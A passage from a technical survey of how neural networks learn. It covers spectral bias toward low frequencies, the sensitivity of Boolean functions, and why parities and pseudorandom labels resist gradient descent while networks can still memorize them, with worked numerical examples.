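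The rule also held in networks that do not meet the assumptions. Basri and colleagues trained networks on single waves and counted the epochs until the error fell to 5%. The time grew as k^1.94 for networks with one or five hidden layers, and as k^2.11 for a network with ten hidden layers and shortcut connections. With cross-entropy loss, the exponent was 2.34. For points on an ordinary sphere, the time grew roughly as k³, and the researchers expect even faster growth in higher dimensions.

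The k² rule describes a trend and can be far off for a particular run. In one demonstration, a network was trained on the sum of two waves with frequencies 4 and 14. It fitted the slower wave after 50 epochs, but the whole function only after about 22,000. That is about 440 times as long, whereas the k² rule would give about 12 times.

A small change in architecture can have a larger effect than any change in frequency. For example, removing the thresholds makes the eigenvalues of all odd frequencies from 3 upward exactly zero, so the network cannot represent even a simple function like cos(3x). Basri and colleagues fitted such a network, with 2,000 hidden units, to 51 points on the curve of cos(3x). It matched every point using only even frequencies, but was very inaccurate between the points.

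### A long smooth function and a short rough one

Consider two functions on the circle. One is a sum of waves up to frequency 10,

f(x) = a_1 cos(x) + b_1 sin(x) + … + a_10 cos(10x) + b_10 sin(10x),

with 20 coefficients drawn at random and written with 16 bits each. No program can supply the coefficients in appreciably fewer than 320 bits, except by rare luck. The other function is sin(1000x), which takes ten characters, or 80 bits in ordinary text encoding.

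The part of f that takes longest to learn has frequency 10. By the k² rule, sin(1000x) takes (1000/10)² = 10,000 times as long to learn, although its description is only a quarter the length of f's.

It also takes far more data. With 1,001 evenly spaced training points, sin(1000x) has exactly the same values as −sin(x) at every point. A network would quickly fit those points with the slow wave and be wrong almost everywhere else. Telling frequency 1,000 apart from all lower frequencies takes more than 2,000 evenly spaced points. Basri and colleagues apply Arora and colleagues' generalization bound to sums of waves and find that the expected loss on new inputs is at most about

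√( 2π Σ α_k² k² / n ),

where α_k is the coefficient of frequency k and n is the number of examples. If the squares of the coefficients add up to 1 and no frequency exceeds 10, the bound is at most 0.11 for 50,000 examples. For a single wave of frequency 1,000 and the same size it is about 11, which guarantees nothing. Lowering it to 0.11 would take 10,000 times as many examples.

The two descriptions differ by only about 240 bits, so a change of programming language could reverse which one is longer. Writing each coefficient of f with 1,000 bits instead of 16 widens the gap by lengthening the description of f to 20,000 bits. The highest frequency in f is still 10, so f is no rougher than before. More precise coefficients can therefore make the description of a smooth function arbitrarily long.

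### Exact and approximate descriptions

Most of those extra bits make no visible difference. If the coefficients lie between −1 and 1, rounding them to b bits typically changes the function by about 2^(−b) of its size. At 8 bits per coefficient, f takes 160 bits to specify and is off by about 0.4%. At 4 bits per coefficient, it takes 80 bits, as many as the text of sin(1000x), and is off by about 6%.

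The length of an exact description must therefore be kept apart from the length of an approximate one, which is the shortest program for any function within some tolerance ε of the target:

K_ε(f) = min { K(g) : g differs from f by at most ε }.

Training finds an approximation, so K_ε is the fairer measure of what a network has learned. An error of 5%, the threshold in the experiments on waves, corresponds to about 4.3 correct bits in a coefficient (log2 20). In the kernel model, when the waves of frequency 10 reach that error, the coefficients of frequency 5 and below are already accurate to 16 bits on the training points. Each further bit at frequency 10 takes the same additional time, so reaching 16 bits takes 3.7 times as long as reaching 4.3. Reaching an error of 5% on sin(1000x) takes about 2,800 times as long as reaching 16 bits at frequency 10. Training time grows in proportion to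 the number of correct bits and to the square of the frequency.

Allowing some error shortens the description of a smooth function much more than that of random labels. A program that may get 5% of the random CIFAR-10 labels wrong still needs about 144,000 of the 166,000 bits, which follows from counting the lists of labels that differ from a given list in at most 2,500 places.

With only 20 coefficients, f has a short approximation, so it is a poor counterexample to the claim that training favors short programs. Other smooth functions have no short approximation. The random linear rule on pictures of 3,072 numbers is as smooth as a function of its size can be, but approximating it with an error of 5% takes about 4.3 bits per coefficient, or about 13,000 bits in all.

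### Sensitivity: smoothness for strings of bits

The smallest change to a string of bits is flipping one bit. The sensitivity of a function at a given string is the number of single-bit flips that change the output, and its average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all strings. For the majority of three bits, the strings 000 and 111 have sensitivity 0 and the other six have sensitivity 2, so the average is 1.5. For strings of n bits, a function that copies the first bit has average sensitivity 1, majority has about √n, and a random function has about n/2. Parity has the maximum, n, because every flip changes the output.

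Sensitivity is closely related to frequency. If the bits are written as +1 and −1, every function of them is a weighted sum of products of bits, and each product is a parity over some set P of positions. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, use the identity

average sensitivity = Σ λ_P² |P|,

where λ_P is the weight of the parity over P and |P| is the number of positions in it. The size of the set plays the part of frequency. The majority of three bits is (x1 + x2 + x3)/2 − x1x2x3/2. Its three single bits contribute 3/4 to the sum and its triple product another 3/4, which again gives 1.5.

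Low sensitivity limits how long a function's description needs to be, but that limit can still be large. *Smooth Boolean functions are easy* (2015) proves that if no string has sensitivity above s, the function's values on all strings within 2s bit flips of a single string determine its values on all other strings. For 40-bit inputs and s = 2, 102,091 bits are therefore enough to specify the function, whereas a full table of outputs takes about a trillion. Many such functions have much shorter programs.

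Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, compared Transformers with LSTMs. They first measured the sensitivity of untrained networks with weights drawn at random from a wide range. The great majority of Transformers computed functions of very low sensitivity, while the LSTMs' functions were more sensitive. With the starting weights used in practice, both kinds of network had low sensitivity. They then trained both on 1,000 random strings of 40 bits with random labels. Sensitivity rose throughout training, but once both had fitted every label, the Transformers computed much less sensitive functions than the LSTMs.

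In their most relevant experiment, the researchers picked five positions in a 50-bit string at random and built a lookup table that gave each of the 32 possible patterns at those positions a random label. Specifying such a function takes about 21 bits for the positions and 32 for the table, and usually no shorter description exists. Transformers generalized perfectly on all ten tables the researchers drew, even with 10% of the training labels wrong. LSTMs struggled to exceed 75% accuracy on new strings, although they could reach 100% on the training set, including the wrong labels. So a Transformer can learn a patternless table and apply it to new strings, provided the table depends on few bits.

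Transformers did not generalize well on strings of 100 bits with five relevant positions. They also did poorly on 40-bit parity, which LSTMs learned well, so low sensitivity does not make a function easier for every architecture. Transformers did not consistently have lower sensitivity than LSTMs after training on two collections of movie reviews. Bhattamishra and colleagues caution that the preference for low sensitivity does not directly explain why Transformers are so good at learning functions that depend on only a few bits.

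### Why sensitive Transformers are fragile

Hahn and Rofin explain the preference for smooth functions through the geometry of the weights. A Transformer combines positions by averaging, so flipping one bit in a string of n bits changes the average by only about 1/n. Layer normalization, which rescales the network's internal values to a fixed spread, can magnify this change enough to reverse the output. But small changes in the weights can greatly change the amount of magnification.

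They prove a lower bound on how much a tiny random shift of the weights changes the output. For outputs of +1 or −1 and very long strings, the average squared change is at least the average sensitivity divided by the string length n, minus a term that is negligible in wide networks. For parity, this bound is close to 1, which is the change from replacing every output with zero. For majority, it is about 1/√n, which approaches zero as strings get longer. The weights that compute a sensitive function are therefore isolated points, and training has to land almost exactly on one of them.

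Their experiments are consistent with this. They trained Transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and measured the same quantity, called sharpness. It rose steadily with string length for parity and stayed far lower for majority and for copying the first bit. They also trained Transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 strings of ten bits, labeled by a random function. The networks' labels for the remaining strings made the whole function less sensitive than the original random function. Sensitivity was even lower with less training data.

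Letting the network write down intermediate results removes the difficulty. For parity, the network can output the running parity after each bit, and each output depends on only two earlier symbols. With these intermediate outputs, sharpness stayed low even for strings of around 300 bits. The function from input to final answer is as sensitive as before, so the difficulty comes from computing it in one pass.

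The theorem describes the shape of the loss for very long strings, but not how training proceeds. Hahn and Rofin also point out that a bias toward low sensitivity does not necessarily help on real tasks. According to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), Vasudeva and colleagues extended the idea beyond bit strings and found that lower sensitivity was associated with greater robustness and flatter minima.

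Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* that average sensitivity leaves out relevant information, namely how many strings have each sensitivity value. For long enough inputs, a randomly initialized Transformer almost surely computes a function with many strings of low sensitivity. The weights that compute functions with no strings of sensitivity zero form a set with zero volume. Parity is one such function, and so is copying the first bit, since flipping that bit always changes the output. Majority has an enormous number of strings of sensitivity zero, and Transformers learned it reliably.

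Kövér and colleagues call the excluded functions unlearnable, a stronger claim than the experiments support at practical lengths. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained Transformers that learned to copy a single bit from strings of up to 700 bits. The theorem requires one fixed set of weights to work for strings of every length, with a margin of confidence that never shrinks.

### Architectures that favor rougher functions

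Spectral bias could come from gradient descent or from the architecture. To separate the two, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) studied untrained networks in *Neural Redshift*. They gave the networks random weights, evaluated them on a grid of inputs, and measured the frequency of the resulting functions. Nearly all the ReLU networks computed low-frequency functions, whatever their depth and the size of their weights.

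With other activation functions (tanh, Gaussian and sine), frequency rose steeply with depth and with the size of the weights. Layer normalization removed the effect of weight size, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept frequency low at any depth. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention does, raised frequency. Width had no effect. The researchers also built a network that produces all frequencies equally strongly when its weights are random. Its outputs looked like white noise, and although gradient descent could train it, it was useless in practice.

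Low-frequency outputs in these experiments were also easier to compress, but this link between smoothness and short programs holds only for the kinds of functions that random networks produce. A short program can also print a high-frequency wave, because the wave repeats itself.

Trained networks showed the same preference. Teney and colleagues trained networks to determine whether the sum of a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, divided by M, leaves a remainder of at most M/2. They used M = 10, 7 and 4. With a smaller M, the answer changes more often as the sum grows, but all three rules fit on one line of code. A ReLU network generalized only for M = 10. It could reach perfect training accuracy on the other two rules but failed on new inputs. Some networks with other activation functions generalized on all three once the researchers had tuned a factor that scales the input to each activation.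 The faster-changing rules needed a larger factor.

These results show that whether a neural network favors smooth functions depends on its design. The claim that networks favor them still stands for those with ReLU-like units, residual connections, normalization and ordinary weight sizes, which describes most networks in use. Untrained copies of the language model GPT-2 also produced fairly simple sequences of tokens, and changing the activation function changed how complex the sequences were. Most of the other experiments used small networks.

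*Spectral Energy Centroid* (2026) studied networks trained to reproduce a single image or signal and likewise found that depth raises the favored frequency, while width hardly matters for most designs. *Optimizing Rank for High-Fidelity Implicit Neural Representations* (2025) uses the Muon optimizer to counter the bias toward low frequencies. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn their activation functions, have more even kernel eigenvalues and learn high frequencies sooner, according to *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025), but their training can be less stable.

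The sources seem to conflict on which activations favor low frequencies most. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) describes smooth activations such as tanh as strengthening spectral bias and ReLU as weakening it, while Teney and colleagues found the strongest preference for low frequencies with ReLU. Weight size probably explains the difference. With small weights, a tanh unit is almost linear and its kernel has no corner, so the eigenvalues fall faster than 1/k². With large weights, the same unit is close to a step function, and stacking such steps produces rapid changes.

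Smoothness also depends on how the input is encoded, just as a program's length depends on the programming language. If a network receives cos(1000x) and sin(1000x) instead of x, it can learn sin(1000x) by copying the second input. Rahaman and colleagues similarly found that when the data lie on a curve winding through a larger space, more complicated curves make high frequencies easier to learn.

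Favoring smooth functions is not always an advantage either. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an outer training loop to choose the activation function that generalized best on each data set. For image classification, the search started from ReLU, found a function very close to GELU, a widely used smooth variant of ReLU, and gained little. On 16 tables of real-world records, where a small change such as a different day of the week can change the answer, learned activations let plain networks catch up with decision trees, and the improved networks computed rougher functions.

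Image classifiers can generalize better without becoming smoother everywhere. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) found that changes to training that raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies close to the examples of each class.

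## How much the gradient reveals about the target function

Smoothness predicts training time well for waves, but it ranks some functions of bits in the wrong order of difficulty. In strings of 1,000 bits, majority has an average sensitivity of about 25, while the parity of three chosen bits has only 3. Yet majority should be much easier to learn by gradient descent. Each bit has a correlation of about 0.025 with the majority, so the gradient moves every weight in the right direction from the start. Knowing one or two of the chosen bits gives no evidence about the parity of all three.

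These two functions differ in their gradient signal, which is how much the gradient of the average error over all inputs depends on which function is the target.

### The variance across possible targets

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues measure the signal as a variance. Suppose the target h comes at random from a family H of candidates. Let F_h(w) be the average error, over all inputs, of a network with weights w. The signal at w is

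Var = E_h ‖∇F_h(w) − M(w)‖²,

where M(w) is the mean of the gradients for all the candidates. If the variance is zero, gradient descent takes the same step whatever the target is. This variance is unrelated to the noise that SGD gets from sampling examples.

Their theorem applies when the candidates are mutually uncorrelated, so that h(x)h'(x) averages to zero for any two of them, and when h(x)² averages to at most 1. Then

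Var ≤ G² / |H|,

where |H| is the number of candidates and G² is the average squared length of the gradient of the network's output.

In the proof for squared error, p(x) is the network's output, g(x) is the gradient of that output with respect to the weights, and h(x) is the target. The gradient of the error is the average of (p(x) − h(x)) g(x), so the target affects it only through the average of h(x) g(x). For a single weight j, this average is the correlation between the target and g_j, the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. The candidate targets are uncorrelated, so they behave like perpendicular directions, and a version of Pythagoras' theorem shows that the squares of their correlations with g_j add up to at most the average of g_j². The mean squared correlation over the |H| candidates is therefore at most 1/|H| times the average of g_j². Summing over the weights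 gives the bound.

With two bits written as +1 and −1, there are four parities: the constant 1, x1, x2 and x1x2. Suppose g_j is 1 when both bits are +1 and 0 otherwise. Its correlation with each parity is 1/4. Each squared correlation is therefore 1/16, and the four add up to 1/4, which equals the average of g_j².

The product of two different parities is another parity, which averages to zero, so all 2^d parities on d bits are uncorrelated with each other. For 30 bits, the variance of the gradient across parities is at most a billionth of G², and the typical difference between gradients is at most G/32,768. A gradient estimated from n examples has sampling noise of about G/√n, so it takes about a billion examples for the noise to fall to the size of that difference. The bound holds for every architecture, whatever its width or depth. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also cite a 2016 result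 by Shamir that gives a similarly small variance for a periodic function of a weighted sum of the inputs.

The loss surface for parity can be nearly flat without having any spurious local minima. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) examines a model built from a tree of small multiplication tables, which can compute the parity of n bits exactly. The paper proves that the model has no spurious local minima of the relevant kind. But from a point where the model has "halfway" learned parity, the loss along any descending path at first falls no faster than about the n/2-th power of the distance traveled.

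### Statistical queries

Learning theorists studied this limit before deep learning became common. A statistical-query algorithm chooses a function of the input and label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average over all examples, accurate to within some tolerance. It never receives individual examples. The gradient of the average error is a list of such averages, one for each weight. Kearns proved in 1998 that these algorithms need exponentially many queries to learn some parities. According to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022), learning a parity over k of n bits requires about n^k noisy queries, although about k log n examples contain enough information to identify the bits.

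If the labels have no noise, an algorithm that uses individual examples instead of averages can learn a parity quickly. Each labeled string gives a linear equation modulo 2, whose unknowns are bits that mark which positions belong to the parity. About n examples determine these bits, and Gaussian elimination solves the equations quickly. This method fails when the labels are noisy, and researchers believe that any algorithm then needs a number of computing steps that grows roughly as n^k to learn parities of k bits.

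*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) equates hardness for statistical queries with a weak gradient signal, but says that a limit on queries can be applied to a training run only after proving that approximate averages are enough to reproduce the run.

With small batches, such a proof can be impossible, because the gradient of one example is not an average and can reveal the whole example. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) constructed a network and starting weights with which SGD, using one example per step, emulates any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination. In *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) showed how this depends on the batch size b and the rounding error ρ of the gradient. If b is below 1/(8ρ), SGD on a suitable network can emulate any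 algorithm that learns from examples. If b is far above log(n)/ρ², where n is the number of input bits, SGD can learn no more than statistical-query algorithms can. For ρ = 1/1,024 and n = 1,000, the first condition requires a batch of fewer than 128 examples, and the second requires many millions.

Batches of ordinary size can therefore be small enough to avoid the limit. But the networks that avoid it have a learning algorithm built by hand into their starting weights, and there is no evidence that a network with random starting weights would discover Gaussian elimination.

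### A rule of 8,000 bits and a rule of 78 bits

Suppose a target function has 1,000 inputs, each +1 or −1 at random. If the target is a linear rule β·x with 1,000 random 8-bit coefficients, scaled so that their squares add up to 1, it takes 8,000 bits to specify. Another possible target is the parity of 10 of the inputs. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose the 10 positions, so this target takes log2(2.6 × 10^23), or about 78 bits, plus a short loop to compute the parity.

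A linear model w·x can learn the linear rule. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for weight i is w_i − β_i. When the weights start at zero, the exact gradient is −β, which contains all 8,000 bits. With one fresh example per step and a step size of 1/1,000, each step removes on average a thousandth of the remaining squared error in the weights. After about 11,000 steps, the typical error in a coefficient is 1/256 of the coefficient's typical size.

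For the parity, the gradient of the same linear model contains no information about the target. The label has zero correlation with every input and with every product of up to nine inputs, and someone who knows nine of the ten relevant bits can still only guess the label. A nonlinear network can detect the parity only through the parts of its hidden units that depend jointly on nine or more bits, and these parts are tiny.

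Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, conjecture that ordinary fully connected networks trained on a fresh example at every step need about d^(k−1) steps to learn a product of k out of d inputs, when k is at least 2. For a linear rule with Gaussian inputs, they conjecture about d steps. The last row of the table uses these formulas without constants or logarithms.

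| | Linear rule on 1,000 inputs | Parity of 10 of 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Bits to specify | 8,000 | 78 |
| Examples enough to determine it | 1,000 | 100 |
| SGD steps | 1,000 | 10^27 |

At a billion steps per second, 10^27 steps would take about 32 billion years. The parity is hard to learn even though fewer examples are enough to determine it. A wrong choice of ten positions gives the right label on a random string half the time, so the expected number of wrong choices that fit 100 examples is 2.6 × 10^23 / 2^100, or about 1/5,000,000.

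A short description does help a method that searches through programs. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model propose short programs, ran each one and kept the one with the lowest held-out error. With 200 labeled examples, this often recovered the exact rule for several tasks, including variants of parity. Transformers trained with SGD on the same tasks could fit the training examples but did not generalize reliably. Singhal and colleagues also prove that a form of SGD that changes one weight at a time, and uses each example's gradient to b bits of precision, needs at least on the order of √N / 2^b fresh examples, where N is the number of possible parities. For the 10-bit parity and b = 8, this is about 2 billion. That is far below the conjectured 10^27, but it is proved, and it is enough to rule out learning from a few hundred examples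 with this form of SGD.

### How networks find parities of a few bits

A parity over very few bits is learnable. Barak and colleagues trained 15 network designs on parities of two, three or four bits in strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits. For every combination they tried, at least one step size gave perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs, though the narrowest networks and the Transformer also needed batches of at least 16 examples. Training time on these small problems grew roughly as the string length raised to a power proportional to the number of bits in the parity, and that power was larger for longer strings.

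The error typically stayed near 50% for most of the run and then dropped suddenly. Despite the sudden drop, two results suggest that the network wasn't finding the answer by random search. A random search would sometimes succeed early, but none of a million runs did. Runs from the same starting weights also took similar times even when they saw different examples.

Barak and colleagues explain the gradual progress behind the flat error curve with a single ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1. The unit is active when most bits are +1. For weight i, the gradient is minus the average of the label times x_i over strings that activate the unit, with inactive strings counted as zero. If bit i belongs to the parity, multiplying by x_i cancels it and leaves a parity of k − 1 bits. Otherwise the product is a parity of k + 1 bits. Majority has a weaker correlation with the larger parity, so the gradient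 is larger at the relevant weights. (In this example the string length n is odd and k is even.)

The formula for majority's correlations gives these sizes for strings of 31 bits:

| Bits in the parity | Gradient at relevant weights | Gradient at other weights | Examples until the noise equals the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.072 | 0.0025 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.0025 | 0.0003 | 100,000 |

Adding two bits to the parity multiplies the number of examples needed by about a thousand, close to 31². In general, identifying the relevant bits from this gradient takes about n^(k−1) examples. SGD can amplify the small difference step by step, because larger weights on the relevant bits strengthen the signal. Barak and colleagues prove that a two-layer network learns this way, but their proof requires starting weights of +1 and −1 and very large batches. Their experiments succeeded with other starting weights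 and with batches as small as one.

### Random functions when every example is new

The gradient signal also indicates when random labels are hard to learn. Abbe and Sandon define a related measure, cross-predictability, as the squared correlation over all inputs between two targets drawn independently from the family, averaged over many draws. For random parities of k out of n bits, it is one divided by the number of ways to choose k positions. It is 2^−n, the lowest possible value, both for random functions, which label each of the 2^n strings by an independent coin flip, and for parities over a random subset of any size.

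Gradient descent on the average over all strings therefore gets as little help with a random 30-bit parity as with a random function on 30-bit strings. Listing the random function takes about a billion bits, and specifying the parity takes 30. Abbe and Sandon prove that the error on new inputs is at least

1/2 − (J/σ) (1/m + C)^(1/4),

where C is the cross-predictability, m is the batch size and σ is the amount of noise added at each step. J is the total length of the steps that the network would take if it trained on random labels. For 100-bit strings and exact averages, the last factor is 2^−25, so the error stays close to one half unless J/σ reaches the millions.

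Other methods distinguish the two targets. Gaussian elimination finds the parity from slightly more than 30 examples, but no method can predict a random function on strings it has not seen.

Networks can still fit random labels on CIFAR-10 because training lowers the average error over 50,000 fixed pictures instead of over all possible pictures. For random two-class labels on N inputs, the cross-predictability is 1/N, here one in 50,000. The differences between gradients are then about G/224, and a full pass through the pictures measures the gradient without sampling noise. Each epoch repeats the same pictures, so a wide network can correct its errors one by one. If every training picture were new and had its own random label, accuracy would stay at 10%.

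### Staircases and leaps

A function that contains a product of many bits can be easy to learn if it also contains simpler terms. Abbe and colleagues compare two functions of four unknown bits among d:

x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 + x1x2x3x4, and x1x2x3x4 alone.

The longer function, called a staircase, takes about d steps to learn, while the product alone takes about d³. With 1,000 bits, the staircase takes about 1,000 steps and the product about a billion. The network first learns x1, which correlates strongly with the output. Once some hidden units depend on x1, the term x1x2 produces a clear gradient at the weight for x2, and the network learns the later bits in the same way. The product alone has no single-bit term to learn first, so the network has to find all four bits together.

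The leap of a function measures this difference. For any ordering of the function's terms, we can count how many new bits each term adds to those before it. The leap is the largest of these counts, in the ordering that makes it smallest. For example, x1 + x1x2x3 + x2x3x4x5x6x7 has a leap of 4, because the last term adds four bits. SGD is conjectured to need about d^(leap−1) steps to learn the function, or about d if the leap is 1.

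Abbe and colleagues trained a network of 300 hidden units on strings of 100 bits. The target was the sum of x1 and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 relevant bits. The error fell in stages, with a long plateau before the network learned each new term. The largest leap is 5, from 9 bits to 14, so the formula gives about 100^4, or 10^8, steps, compared with 10^26 for the 14-bit product alone.

The proof behind the conjecture covers two-layer networks, Gaussian inputs and a modified form of SGD. The conjecture excludes some special choices of coefficients and assumes that the number of relevant bits stays fixed as d grows. For leap 1, *The merged-staircase property* (2022) proves that the staircase condition is necessary and nearly sufficient for two-layer networks to learn from about d examples. However, the known bound grows as e^(e^P), where P is the number of relevant bits, so a long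 staircase could still be impractical. Abbe and colleagues also conjecture that reusing examples lowers the number needed to about d^(leap/2), which would still be 10^15 for the 10-bit parity.

Leap and smoothness can rank functions in opposite orders. For a ten-step staircase with equal coefficients whose squares add up to 1, the sum that gives average sensitivity is 5.5, compared with 4 for a parity of four bits. The staircase is rougher, but with 1,000 inputs it is conjectured to take on the order of 1,000 steps to learn, compared with a billion for the parity. Learning the staircase in so few steps depends on features that change during training. The easier terms don't help a method with fixed features. Kernel methods need about d^D features or examples for a function whose largest product has D bits, whatever other terms it contains.

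The leap probably also helps explain why Bhattamishra and colleagues' Transformers could learn random lookup tables on five hidden bits. Only 14% of such tables have exactly zero correlation with a given bit, so for most tables a network can find the relevant bits one at a time.

Developers can supply the missing steps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network k small pictures of sloping lines and trained it to output the parity of the slopes. Labeling each slope as well made training much faster, and for large k the network made no progress without these extra labels. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a chain of three-bit parities in which revealing one earlier answer leaves a two-bit parity, and the number of examples needed to learn a two-bit parity grows only linearly with the length of the string.

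### Limits for single targets and ordinary SGD

The variance bound assumes that the target is drawn at random from a large family, so it gives no limit for one function chosen in advance, such as the parity of *all* the bits, which takes almost no bits to describe. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, prove that this parity is also hard to learn, at least for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Gaussian starting weights and random noise added at every step. Unless the network size or the number of steps is exponential in the number of bits s, training almost certainly leaves the correlation between output and target below e^(−s/18). The theorem's constants are so large that, with ordinary settings, it applies only when s is at least several hundred, so it does not cover the failures that experiments find near 30 bits.

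The proof depends on which inputs activate a hidden unit. For random Gaussian weights and no threshold, the squared correlation between that set of inputs and the parity averages less than 6e^(−s/4). But a unit with equal weights computes a majority, and its correlation with the parity of all the bits can be as large as about 1/√s. The starting weights can therefore decide whether the network learns the parity. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) proves that SGD can learn parities of all but a few bits with perfect accuracy when the starting weights are +1 or −1. With Gaussian weights, limited-precision gradient descent fails on the same kind of network under a correlation loss. Architecture also matters, since LSTMs learned 40-bit parity in Bhattamishra and colleagues' experiments.

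Another gap in the older theory was that it relied on artificial noise. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) analyzes unmodified SGD with one fresh example per step. In a single unit, each step adds a multiple of the current input to the weights. If the multiples contain almost no information about the target, the weights follow something close to a random walk, and their alignment with any relevant direction stays near 1/√d, where d is the input dimension (about 0.03 for d = 1,000). The argument requires that rare, very large gradients do not dominate.

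Barzilai and Shamir prove that standard SGD on two-layer networks cannot learn certain periodic functions from a number of examples polynomial in d. For a broad set of models and targets that depend on a few directions, SGD needs at least about d^(k−1) examples, or d if k is 1, where k is the lowest degree in the target's expansion. They also describe problems, such as finding a hidden pattern in a noisy multidimensional array, where statistical-query bounds overstate how hard learning is for SGD, so a query bound alone is weaker evidence than a proof about SGD itself.

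Some of these limits also apply to functions other than parities of input bits. The Möbius function of a whole number is 0 if a square larger than 1 divides it. Otherwise it is 1 if the number has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. A few lines of code can compute it by trial division. *On (not) learning the Möbius function* (Pozdnyakov, 2026) considers fully connected networks of any size that receive either a number's remainders modulo many primes or its digits in a fixed prime base. When trained by noisy gradient descent for a number of steps polynomial in the input length, such a network almost certainly does not do noticeably better than always answering zero.

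The proof handles a single fixed target by using a symmetry of training. Rotating the encoding of the inputs doesn't change the network's chances of success, so learning the Möbius function is as hard as learning a random member of a family of rotated copies. The proof then uses number theory to show that no single wave-like function of the remainders or digits correlates more than slightly with the target. The theorem might not apply to a different encoding or a training method without this symmetry, and it doesn't apply to a Transformer with learned encodings. Pozdnyakov still expects such models to fail. He cites experiments by Lowry-Duda in which Transformers predicted better than chance whether the Möbius function was zero, but had trouble predicting its sign.

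## When a short rule and a memorized table both fit the training data

No short program produces random labels, so experiments with them cannot show whether training produces a short rule or a memorized table when both fit the data. Experiments with parity labels can, because a network can fit the training examples with the parity rule, which also covers new inputs, or with something closer to a table of the examples, which does not. The weak gradient signal for parity makes the rule hard to learn but does not hinder memorization.

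### Parity samples that a network memorizes

Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, generated pictures of 13 by 13 grids in which each square was black with probability one half. The label was whether the number of black squares was odd or even. They trained a plain network with three hidden layers of 128 ReLUs on 1,000 of these pictures for up to 80 epochs. The network fitted the training pictures but did no better than guessing on 1,000 new ones.

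Listing the training labels takes 1,000 bits, while a program for the rule needs only a short loop. If the parity covers only some of the squares, the program needs 169 more bits to mark them. Abbe and Sandon expect the same failure for a parity over half of the squares. It doesn't matter which half, because the random starting weights are drawn the same way for every square.

The 1,000 pictures are also more than enough to identify the rule, since Gaussian elimination would find it from fewer than 200. The network still learned a function that agrees with the rule only on the training set.

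Networks can, however, learn parity on much shorter strings. *A rationale from frequency perspective for grokking in training neural network* (2024) trained a network on the parity of ten bits, which has only 1,024 possible inputs. The network first fitted the inputs used for training, and its loss on the remaining inputs fell later. That loss fell sooner when more of the inputs were used for training. Paren's Transformers also learned an 18-bit parity, given enough examples and training steps.

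A perfect fit can also miss the rule because there are too few examples, not only because of gradient descent. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* examines a "parity machine", which splits its N inputs into K groups, takes the sign of a weighted sum in each group and multiplies the signs. One such machine labels the examples, and the theory considers every machine of the same design that fits them perfectly. Up to a critical number of examples, proportional to N, most of these machines do no better than chance on new inputs, with an error of one half, so picking one at random would fail too. Abbe and Sandon's network, by contrast, had enough examples to single out one parity.

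### Labels from a pseudorandom generator

Pseudorandom labels are a harder case than parity, because no efficient method can find their rule. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard cryptographic definition of a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short seed into a long string that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell from coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. Researchers believe that such generators exist but have not proved it. The generator in JAX, a machine learning library, encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the seed as the key.

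Suppose we label each CIFAR-10 picture by encrypting its number in the dataset and turning the result into one of ten classes. A program that contains the cipher and the seed, perhaps a few thousand bits long, can print all 50,000 labels. Truly random labels would take about 166,000 bits. A network should still take about as long to fit either list. If it fitted the encrypted labels noticeably faster, anyone could tell the lists apart by timing the training, and the cipher would not be secure. Finzi and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue that quicksort, a sorting method that makes random choices, must run almost as fast with pseudorandom choices as with truly random ones.

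This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but ordinary random-label experiments come close to testing it because their labels usually come from a pseudorandom generator too.

Limiting Kolmogorov complexity to programs that run quickly would not change the conclusion, because the program with the cipher and the seed is fast as well as short. Finding the seed is the difficult part, so Finzi and colleagues use a measure that depends on the observer. They look for the model that minimizes the combined length of the model and the data encoded with it, considering only models that run in limited time and do not depend on which seed was drawn. They prove that encoding n bits of output from a secure generator takes at least about n − 2 bits, however short the seed. The model is only a constant number of bits long, because an efficient observer finds almost no structure to put into it.

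The hidden rule can even be a small neural network. *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021) uses generators in which each output bit depends on only k bits of the seed. An input specifies k positions in the seed, and a fixed formula computes its label from the bits at those positions. A network with one hidden layer of 2^k units can compute every label, so 32 units are enough when k is 5. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) uses the same kind of generator and assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish these labels from independent random ones. If so, no efficient training method learns this small network from its labels.

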